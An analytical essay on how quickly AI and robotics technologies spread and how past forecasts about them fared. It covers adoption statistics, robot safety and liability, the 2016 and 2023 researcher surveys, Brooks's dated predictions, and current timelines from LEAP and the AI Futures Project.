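Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), argues that people make bad predictions because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds. A new research idea usually takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Excitement about it can spread within months. A well-engineered software product then takes about 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the world economy takes over 50 years of continuous use at scale.

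Brooks's example for hardware is the self-driving car. He attended a talk about one driving on a freeway near Munich in 1987, rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and rode in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco in 2026. Waymo's fleet was still tiny compared with the number of cars in the city. Strong demand does not necessarily speed things up either. Brooks knows of no robot that can dependably help an elderly person with even one task such as getting out of bed, washing or using the toilet, although the shortage of carers has been foreseeable for decades.

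The pattern is real, but the numbers are rough guides, because Brooks chose technologies that spread slowly and others have spread faster. The iPhone went on sale in 2007, and by 2013 more than half of American adults had a smartphone, according to the Pew Research Center. Factories, shops and mobile networks were already in place, and people could buy a phone without reorganising a business around it. A household robot would have some of these advantages if it worked well, but a surgical robot would have very few.

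Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, attribute the delay more to institutions than to manufacturing. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on their 2025 essay of the same name, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, developing products, early adoption and adaptation. For language models, the product might be a code editor, and early adoption might mean individuals using it to build simple apps. Adaptation is when organisations, laws and habits change to make full use of the technology.

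Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. Factory electrification is a standard example. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor, which saved little. Large gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later piece by Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

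Their forecast therefore doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. If the remaining obstacles are outside the AI system, a more capable system won't necessarily remove them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge developed with Claude and released in November 2026 is weak evidence against this view, since mathematicians could check it without changing how any hospital or factory operates.

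Products can also fail when they reach real users. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of hospital systems that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, according to the British magazine Prospect. In 2021 Wong and colleagues tested a widely used system from the medical records company Epic on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The system raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

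That case supports part of their argument, since turning a prediction into a useful product was harder than it looked. But it undermines another part, since hundreds of hospitals had adopted the system without waiting for good evidence because it came with software they already used.

### How quickly people and businesses have adopted AI

AI has spread among individuals far faster than Brooks's 20 years. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that the share of American adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025, while the share of workers using it at work rose from 33% to 41%.

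Businesses have moved more slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI in the first months of 2026. The rate was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail. International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that 25% of business establishments used AI by December. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable because the Bureau widened its question that month from AI that helps produce goods or services to AI in any business function.

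Adoption looks lower when measured by share of firms than by share of workers, since most firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but these firms employed 32% of workers. Use within these firms was fairly limited. 57% had AI in three or fewer business functions, two-thirds used it only to support people's work, and 2% had cut jobs because of it.

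A survey of more than 6,000 executives in four countries found a much higher adoption rate, with 69% of companies using AI. But *High hopes* (Klement, 2026) reports that average use was only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over three years. Their estimates may be no more reliable than those of the programmers METR studied, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Still, the estimates give little reason to think that the first wave of adoption changed much inside most companies.

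These figures are consistent with both slow and fast change. Access to AI has spread extremely fast, while the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor describe has barely begun. That gap fits their theory, but it also fits one in which reorganisation follows a few years later. Most of the figures also predate the strongest AI agents, which can do long tasks without much change to how the people around them work.

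### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The slow cases from history all relied on people to install the technology. A coding agent can write the software that connects an AI system to a company's old databases, and a language model can train employees to use it. Robots may benefit too, since Physical Intelligence's π0.7 learned some new chores from spoken coaching, which is much quicker than recording hours of demonstrations. If installation is mostly skilled mental work, better AI should make it cheaper.

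AgiBot says its first factory workstation took about four months to go live, but later copies took one to two weeks (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). If the first station took four months and each copy took two weeks, a factory that installed ten identical stations one after another would finish in about eight months. Ten stations that each did a different job could take more than three years if every one needed four months. The speed-up came from repeating a solved problem, so it is better evidence for the value of standard workstations than for AI that installs itself. More adaptable robots would help by letting factories reuse the same setup for more jobs.

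Software companies also still send people to their customers. OpenAI has engineers who work inside customers' businesses, including the tractor maker John Deere. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that developers accept they have to do the slow work of adoption. It could also be temporary, with engineers learning what later agents will do by themselves.

AI will probably shorten the programming, planning and training involved in installation. It can do less about a two-year equipment budget, a shortage of gears or a safety test that has to run for 1,000 hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* restates the essay's list of limits as building products, changing workflows and dealing with regulation. Of these, AI seems most likely to speed up building products and least likely to speed up dealing with regulation.

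### A robot that falls when it stops

Pressing the emergency button on a conventional factory robot cuts the power, and brakes hold the arm still. A two-legged humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, so cutting the power can make a 70 kg robot fall on the person who pressed the button.

In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on a standard for robots that actively balance. Without an agreed standard, each factory has to work out what counts as safe and persuade its insurer. Interact Analysis considers the lack of safety standards and rules a key barrier to using humanoids near people. A factory can fence off the robot, but then loses much of the benefit of a machine that fits into spaces designed for workers. Another option is to put the robot's upper body on a wheeled base, which can stop without falling but can't climb stairs.

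Liability is also complicated when a humanoid injures a worker, because the cause might be a faulty joint, the AI model, the company that set up the workstation or a manager who removed the fence. New European Union rules, due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product, so an injured person could claim against the developer of the model as well as the maker of the body. This should make victims' claims easier, but it may also make developers more reluctant to let customers use a general model for jobs the developers haven't tested.

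Regulators can also withdraw permission. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, checks people with diabetes for damage to the retina. A clinic assistant photographs the patient's eyes, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor interpreting the pictures. Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial in 2018 that recruited 900 people at ten clinics. The system detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018, the agency's first authorisation of an AI system to make a diagnosis by itself.

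The developer of the autonomous system carries malpractice insurance for its errors, which is reasonable because the family doctors who buy it are not trained to spot its mistakes. When a tool only advises, a doctor makes the final decision and usually bears much of the responsibility. American law also exempts some advisory software from FDA review if clinicians can check the reasons for its recommendations. A company can therefore often bring an advisory tool to market sooner than an equally accurate autonomous system.

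Even after the authorisation, American doctors had no dedicated billing code for the test until 2021. The authorisation covers only one disease in a defined group of patients. A general language model may be able to discuss thousands of diseases, but a company that wants to sell it as a replacement for a doctor's diagnosis still needs evidence for each use it claims.

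## How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016 machine-learning researchers expected a robot to match a shop assistant at folding laundry by about 2022. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a hard university mathematics contest, by about 2050. AI reached the Putnam milestone in 2025, but robots still fold more slowly than people. The record mostly supports the common view that forecasters are too optimistic about physical work and too cautious about reasoning, but it contains fewer independent cases than it seems to, and some of them show the opposite.

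### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored if it has a date, a probability and a condition that an outsider could check. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, the score is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if it happens and 0.2², or 0.04, if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

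A score of 0.64 is bad, but even a good forecaster will sometimes get one. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events they rate at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. If such a forecaster gives 20% to each of 25 unrelated events, about five will happen, and the average score will be about 0.16. One surprise therefore doesn't show poor calibration. It is still evidence about whom to trust, because a rival who had said 60% gave the event three times the probability.

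Many AI forecasts give only a median date, by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Such a forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens by then. A fairer test of a set of median dates is whether about half the events happen before their dates.

Measured accuracy also depends on which questions are counted. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* covers 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. The Brier score for a small subset of the questions was much worse, at 0.237.

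### The 2016 survey, milestone by milestone

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. For whole occupations, such as truck driver, machines had to do the job better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the dates by which the researchers' combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

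| Milestone | Kind | Even-odds date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | Physical | Early 2022 | Not reached |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | Physical | Late 2024 | Apparently not reached |
| Drive trucks for a living | Physical | 2027 | Not yet due; limited driverless routes |
| Work as a surgeon | Physical | 2053 | Not yet due; parts of operations, in experiments |
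| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | Mental | 2024 | Probably reached, roughly on time |
| Write a good school history essay | Mental | 2026 | Reached about three years early |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Mental | 2050 | Reached about 25 years early |
| Choose and prove theorems fit for top journals | Mental | About 2060 | Proving reached, choosing doubtful |

Both forecast dates for physical tasks that have passed were too early. If each had a 50% chance of being met and the two were independent, both would be missed a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself. Robots have also made some progress on laundry. Dyna's robot folds napkins reliably at perhaps 60% of a person's speed, but the milestone requires human speed and covers more than napkins.

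AI reached the milestones for mental tasks on time or early. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on a Putnam paper, compared with 90 for the best student. The theorem milestone is harder to judge, because it required an AI to choose the theorems as well as prove them, and so far AI has mostly proved statements that people had already written down. Translation is also harder to judge, because there is no agreed test. The survey's summary describes the milestone as outperforming humans, while the wording of the question required only the level of someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation.

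Even the essay result depends on which version of the forecast one uses. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives the predicted date as 2023 and calls it exactly right, but the published paper gives 2026, probably because it averages answers to two forms of the question.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded all 32 of the survey's narrow tasks as of February 2023. He judged that ten had happened, while the surveyed researchers' probabilities had implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19 (lower is better), although his method rounded many probabilities down, which probably made them look slightly worse than they were. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share that happened, would have scored 0.21. The researchers therefore had the overall pace about right but were only a little better at telling which tasks would come first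 than a forecast that gave every task the same chance. Progress was faster than they expected in text and programming, and slower in games and robotics.

The organisers repeated the survey in 2022 with mostly different researchers, whose forecasts were much less accurate. By Alexander's count, nine milestones had happened by 2023, all before the group's median dates and eight outside its 90% range. Some had happened before the survey began. For example, a program beat leading poker professionals in 2019, but the group expected this in 2027.

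Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years ahead that sounds reasonable, such as six, whatever the current year is. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical predicted date moved three years later, about half the shift expected if everyone did this. The good score in 2016 may therefore be partly due to luck.

### How wording moved answers by decades

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for a third study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which appeared in a journal two years later. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every *occupation*, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

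The 69-year gap is hard to defend, because a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, which may have made people think of obstacles they would otherwise have overlooked. But the organisers don't know what caused the gap.

A smaller change, in the answer format, also affected the forecasts. Some respondents named the year by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, while others gave probabilities for fixed years. On the question about all tasks, the first group's answers gave a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's gave the same chance within 34 years.

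The 2016 forecast for surgeons has the same problem, because the answer depended on the question format. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives a median answer of 30 years in one format and 50 in the other, which means 2046 or 2066. The published date of 2053 combines the two formats. If a robot surgeon qualifies in 2055, the first forecast will have been nine years too early and the second eleven years too late.

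Journalists made researchers' dates sound firmer. Weller and Gould, in *This is when robots will start beating humans at every task*, told readers not to expect a human behind the wheel of an 18-wheeler by 2027. The researchers had given only an even chance that the technology would be good enough by then, and had not said that companies would use it.

### The Stanford panel's picture of 2030

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), a report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, describes life in a typical North American city in 2030. Its panel of 17 experts, including Rodney Brooks, gave no probabilities, so their forecasts can't be given a Brier score, and 2030 is still more than three years away. But the panel made enough specific claims to show where it was on track.

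Its boldest claims were that self-driving vehicles would "soon be commonplace" and that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. The panel also cited a forecast that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. Robotaxis are now common in some American cities, but people still drive most cars, and stalled Waymos have caused traffic jams.

The panel's forecasts about homes were more cautious and more accurate. It expected the cost of reliable machinery to limit home robots to narrow jobs, and thought research on handling objects might become useful in homes around 2025. Figure tested its robots on chores in 30 rented homes in 2026, so the forecast was close if a trial counts, but too early if "useful" means a product that people rely on. The panel also mentioned robots that would carry parcels up the stairs to the front door, which are still not in ordinary use.

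In health care, the panel doubted that radiology would be fully automated within 15 years, and expected software to sort images or provide a second check. That still looks broadly right. The panel also reasoned that a specialist would probably have to look at the images anyway. The autonomous eye test authorised in 2018 shows that this reasoning could fail when the task was narrow enough, although the test uses retinal photographs rather than radiology images.

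The panel expected AI tutors to assist teachers in schools without replacing them, and noted the lack of solid evidence that such tools helped pupils learn. AI tutors mostly have that role today. There is now more evidence, but the large trials of 2026 produced conflicting results.

The panel's largest error was to assume, in all these forecasts, that each application of AI would need years of specialised research and its own careful construction. Instead, general language models took over many applications at once. The panel also noted in passing that researchers were giving less attention to theorem proving, which ten years later is the field where AI has most surprised forecasters.

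### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For a few he also gave a latest year, and for some he predicted that the event wouldn't happen before 2050.

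Brooks was right to resist much of the optimism of the time. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and in mid-2026 he declared this correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Waymo has expanded faster in 2026 than he then expected. It had driverless service in 15 metropolitan areas in November, compared with the ten cities he forecast, but it would still have to more than triple that number in about a year to reach 50. He also predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028, and that prediction now looks safe.

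But "no earlier than" forecasts are easy for a pessimist to get right, because they count as correct even if the event never happens. They also aren't scored on how close they come, so if something arrives in 2060, a forecast of "no earlier than 2028" looks as good as one of "no earlier than 2059".

The predictions with a latest date are therefore more revealing, and their record is mixed. Brooks expected the AI field to agree on its next big thing between 2023 and 2027. Language models fit this well, though Brooks admits he had no idea what the big thing would be and was lucky with the date. He expected tourist flights to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, which he now says won't happen. He also expected a major city to reserve a district for driverless cars by 2031, and thinks that forecast is in grave danger of being wrong. He concludes that he was slightly too optimistic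 overall, though many readers in 2018 thought he was very pessimistic.

Brooks's judgement of robotaxis is less convincing. He had predicted that before 2032, no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points they liked, even within a limited area. Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks doesn't count it, because the cars still rely on human helpers.

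The San Francisco power cut showed that the objection has some merit. But in his January 2026 scorecard Brooks described the original idea of a self-driving car as one with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs". Waymo says its remote staff only advise, so its service arguably fits that description. Brooks also accepted cars with remote help when he judged his 50-city prediction, though that prediction holds either way. If he did the same for the 2032 prediction, he would have been wrong by about eight years.

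His forecast about home robots may also need revisiting. In mid-2026 he wrote that no laboratory had shown a robot able to get around almost any American home, and that many demonstrations took place on what were effectively film sets. That September, Figure published its trials in real homes rather than on sets. The trials tested chores, not stairs and narrow passages, so they don't settle whether a robot can get around almost any home.

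### Company promises that have come due

Companies have made some of the least accurate forecasts. In 2013 Nissan promised several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he told investors that a software update would turn customers' cars into robotaxis, with more than a million on the road in 2020. None of these predictions came true on time. Ford also missed its 2016 target of having a driverless car without a steering wheel in commercial service in 2021, and it closed its main self-driving venture in 2022.

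Brooks points out that a self-driving car was originally meant to be a family car that nobody had to drive, but the term now usually refers to a taxi service. Counting Waymo as the fulfilment of the carmakers' promises therefore gives them credit for a different product from a different company.

Forecasts about humanoid robots have begun to miss in similar ways. In January 2026, when asked when robots would reach human-level ability, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, answered "this year". With less than a month left, robots still can't cook ordinary meals or dependably tidy a stranger's house. One robot has beaten professional table tennis players, which a defender of the forecast could cite, but most people wouldn't take human-level ability to mean excellence at one sport. Huang gave a clear date but didn't make clear what would count as human-level ability, so people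 may never agree on whether he was right.

The industry's boldest statements don't fairly represent all of it. Brooks cites a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* story in which several leaders of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations. Executives also have reasons to sound optimistic when they are raising money, so their boldest promises are better evidence of salesmanship than of what informed people believed. People also remember a spectacular miss longer than a cautious forecast that came true.

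### The Millennium Prize forecast

Forecasters most clearly underestimated the pace of AI progress in mathematics. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists and staff at AI companies. The median forecast gave AI a 20% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance below 30% and another quarter gave one above 81%.

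The paper appeared in November 2025. Within about a year, AI had settled the Navier–Stokes problem and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The median forecast for 2030 therefore scores 0.64, and the one for 2040 scores 0.16.

The timing was more surprising than a 20% chance would imply, because the 20% covered five years. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, and most of the experts would presumably have given the first year less, since they expected AI to keep improving.

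Other forecasts also underestimated AI's progress. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main part of FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of the experts expected 90% or more. By September 2026, a model had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to need more than ten years to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, and more than ten years to install the electrical wiring in a house. Three years later, AI has solved one of these problems, but robots are still at an early stage in handling cables.

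These misses are related, because the same rapid improvement in mathematical reasoning produced the Putnam result, the FrontierMath scores and the Millennium Prize proofs. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would have got all of them wrong. The misses are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, and even a well-calibrated group will sometimes be greatly surprised. But experts who expected the improvement have earned some extra trust on related questions.

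### Cases that break the pattern

Short-range forecasts of AI reasoning have been much more accurate. In an online survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
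| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

Forecasters predicted progress in mathematics almost exactly, but overestimated it in programming and underestimated it in hacking. Many of them were young AI professionals who expected very fast progress, which may explain why they did better on mathematics than broader groups. They also forecast only one year ahead, but they still expected leading AI companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, when it reached $30.4 billion.

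People who expect fast AI progress can also overestimate it. The AI Futures Project is best known for a scenario in which AI automates its own development very quickly. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the group's staff did worst relative to other forecasters when predicting AI performance on a test of AI research engineering, because they predicted too much progress.

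Older forecasts provide more exceptions. The AI researcher Brundage gave a 60% chance each to speech recognition soon being essentially solved and to a certain kind of progress at the computer game StarCraft. He later marked both forecasts as false, which gives each a Brier score of 0.36. The 2016 survey's clearest failure also involved software. Researchers expected AI to beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within about three years, but Alexander found that this still hadn't happened in 2023.

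Physical technology has also occasionally moved faster than forecasters expected. Brooks's 2032 date for robotaxis was far too late, if "robotaxi" is given its ordinary meaning. He also did not foresee how often SpaceX would launch its Falcon 9 rocket, which had flown 46 times after eight years and 582 times after 16. SpaceX achieved this more through manufacturing and repeated use than through AI, but manufacturing and repeated use are what usually slow robots down.

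The pattern therefore holds best for long-range forecasts made since about 2016, which tended to be too optimistic about household robots and private self-driving cars and too cautious about mathematics. Part of this contrast may come from who made the forecasts, since company executives made many of the missed promises about cars, while academics and outside experts made most of the cautious forecasts about mathematics. The contrast still appears in the 2016 survey, where the same researchers answered both kinds of question, but only two of the survey's dates for physical tasks in the table have passed.

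Forecasters revise their estimates after surprises, which is another reason against a fixed correction, such as adding five years to every robot forecast. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasters may also overreact, making mathematics forecasts too optimistic after the Riemann proof and robot forecasts too cautious after years of missed promises.

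## What forecasters expect now

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, but it remains the broadest source of AI forecasts. Its experts expect robotaxis to provide a fifth of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, and AI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work by about 2050. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027.

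### How the panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years, asking new questions roughly once a month. The 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. Panellists give probabilities and explain their reasoning, so the institute can later check who was right and why.

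Twenty of the industry experts work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which benefit when people expect fast progress. This doesn't seem to distort the results much. The institute's 408 comparisons between expert groups showed 32 statistically significant differences, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Individual experts still disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a single median date shows.

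One of the panel's best-known numbers was also misleading. The institute reported a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes as AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. But the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that description in 2030. A forecaster could be certain that 23% would choose it and still see no chance of a majority doing so. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* sets out the problem, and the institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

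### Robotaxis and ordinary office work

Vehicles at SAE Level 4 or above provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024. For 2030, the median expert predicted 20%, the public 12% and the superforecasters 8%. The share would have to double every year to rise from 0.27% to 20% in six years.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel's research, assumed almost exactly that. Reynolds, in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, gives Mayland's medians as 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert forecast 7.3% for 2027, which would require the share to triple every year until then and grow much more slowly afterwards.

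Growth so far looks more like Mayland's forecast. Waymo gave about 150,000 paid rides a week in late 2024 and now gives more than half a million, so its weekly rides have slightly less than doubled each year. If the total number of ride-hailing trips has stayed about the same, Waymo's share is a little under 1% and would have to grow roughly eightfold to reach 7.3% in 2027.

Mayland also thought his forecast might be wrong if an accident followed by a regulatory backlash stopped growth for a year. That would halve his 2030 forecast to about 9%, close to the superforecasters' median. California's freeway ban is a milder version of such a setback, since Waymo's rides on city streets have continued.

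The panel's forecast for assistance tools is less specific, because it counts any use of generative AI and could come true even if few of the tools adapt to their users. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, or about seven hours of a 40-hour week, up from about 4% in November 2024. The public expected 10%.

### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that a robot would never be able to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar home. Imnovation's *The Dawn of Intelligent Robotics and the Shift in How We Work* reports that the panel in the robotics survey expects robots to manage it from 2034. In *The robot coffee test*, the fund manager Gunz (2026) gives the same median date and the full conditions, which require the robot to make coffee in three unfamiliar places as complex as an ordinary home, "without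 making any mistakes".

Making coffee is easier for robots than working in an unfamiliar kitchen. 張 (2026) reports in *AI走進現實物理世界 從機械臂到人形機器人製作咖啡* that one Chinese company has installed more than 1,000 coffee robots, which have made over four million cups. But for those robots, the cups are always in a known place. Woods (2025), in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*, gives the similar example of making tea in a stranger's house. The robot would have to tell tea from spices and work out whether to use an electric kettle or the stove, which Woods considered almost impossible for robots at the time.

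The ban on mistakes also makes the test hard. If each kitchen requires 20 steps, a robot needs a success rate of about 98.9% per step to have an even chance of completing all 60 steps across three kitchens. Figure's robot finished 56% of its chores in strangers' homes. If it were equally successful at making coffee, it would get through three kitchens about 18% of the time. At that rate, a team allowed several attempts could expect to pass fairly soon, so the date of a pass depends partly on whether the judges count failed attempts.

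Some other estimates are earlier than 2034 and some are later. The panel's "slow progress" scenario for 2030 includes household robots that make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* includes a guess that AI has less than a one in 1,000 chance of reaching even that scenario's capabilities by 2030. This seems too pessimistic about household robots, since Figure's humanoid can already load a dishwasher. 張 reports that Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told a forum that general-purpose robots were at least five years from entering homes, and perhaps ten or more.

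### Surgery without a surgeon

According to Imnovation, the panel expects that between 2034 and 2040 a robot will remove a person's appendix without human intervention. Imnovation lists regulation, malpractice liability and resistance from surgeons among the obstacles. The Seoul team's robot has removed the appendixes of three live rabbits, but a surgeon placed its instruments and told it which phase of the operation it was in. This is closest to Level 2, at which a person gives the robot specific tasks, on the autonomy scale that the American College of Surgeons reproduces.

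As of June 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first fully autonomous surgery or procedure be performed* (2023) gave a median date of July 2032, with a 50% chance that the date falls between early 2029 and early 2037. This is earlier than the panel's range, but the question covers any surgery or procedure. A dental robot that drills a jaw and places an implant might satisfy a generous judge today, while soft-tissue operations such as an appendectomy are much harder.

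### Sceptics, analysts and sellers

Brooks predicted in January 2026 that robots in actual use would remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036. He has a commercial interest in the question as a founder of Robust.AI, whose warehouse robots roll on wheels and don't have humanlike hands. His forecast is compatible with the panel's, because a robot could make coffee in 2034 with a simple gripper and still be unable to button a shirt or find a coin in a pocket.

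David Reger, chief executive of the German robot maker Neura Robotics, predicts that robots will do every physical task within two to five years, which is one of the boldest forecasts. Taken literally, it includes plumbing, surgery and repairing other robots, all by about the end of 2031. Reger sells robots, and his company needs investors. The forecast would be wrong even if a robot could do half of those jobs by then, though that would be an extraordinary success.

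Investors also have an interest in high forecasts. Bessemer (2026), a venture capital firm that backs robotics companies, cites a projection of a $38 billion robotics market by 2035 and calls it conservative. The market research firm Interact Analysis expects humanoids to take off in 2032. It sells its research to manufacturers, who presumably want accurate forecasts, but it would sell few reports on a market with no future.

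Engineers expect humanoids somewhat sooner. For *How AI Will Reshape Life by 2030* (2026), the professional engineering organisation IEEE asked 168 experts how long various technologies would take to reach broad commercial adoption. According to 虎嗅网's *IEEE《2030技术大趋势》* (2026), they expected it to take under two years for autonomous robots that work alongside people, and two to five years for factory humanoids with a sense of touch. Many of these experts work on the technology they rated.

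A World Economic Forum report is more cautious about the same period. It describes four scenarios for 2031, and neither of the two it considers most likely has a robot in most homes, according to Zee News' *Next 5 years will shape robotics future*. In one, robots spread steadily through controlled places such as ports, warehouses and mines. In the other, investors pull out because of broken promises, and robot use shrinks back to specialised industrial jobs.

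### Why one forecast says 2050 and another 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

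The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' even-odds date to the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Before this update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

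Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI could outdo every AI researcher and still be worse than a good architect at drawing plans. A company might also keep such a system to itself, whereas the panel's definition requires one that customers can buy. But the definitions don't explain the whole gap, because Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, which is a higher standard of skill than the panel's.

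The dates of the two forecasts also matter, because the panel answered in April and May 2026, before AI settled Navier–Stokes or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. The panel's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

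The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028. If that horizon doubles every 196 days, the long-run rate METR found for the 50% horizon, it will grow from 3.1 to eight hours in about nine months, reaching that level by early 2027. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply or given little weight to the trend.

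The two groups also rely on different evidence. The AI Futures Project uses a mathematical model in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so its dates are sensitive to any sign of acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had barely changed. Three months later, they changed their timelines substantially because of a single report by METR.

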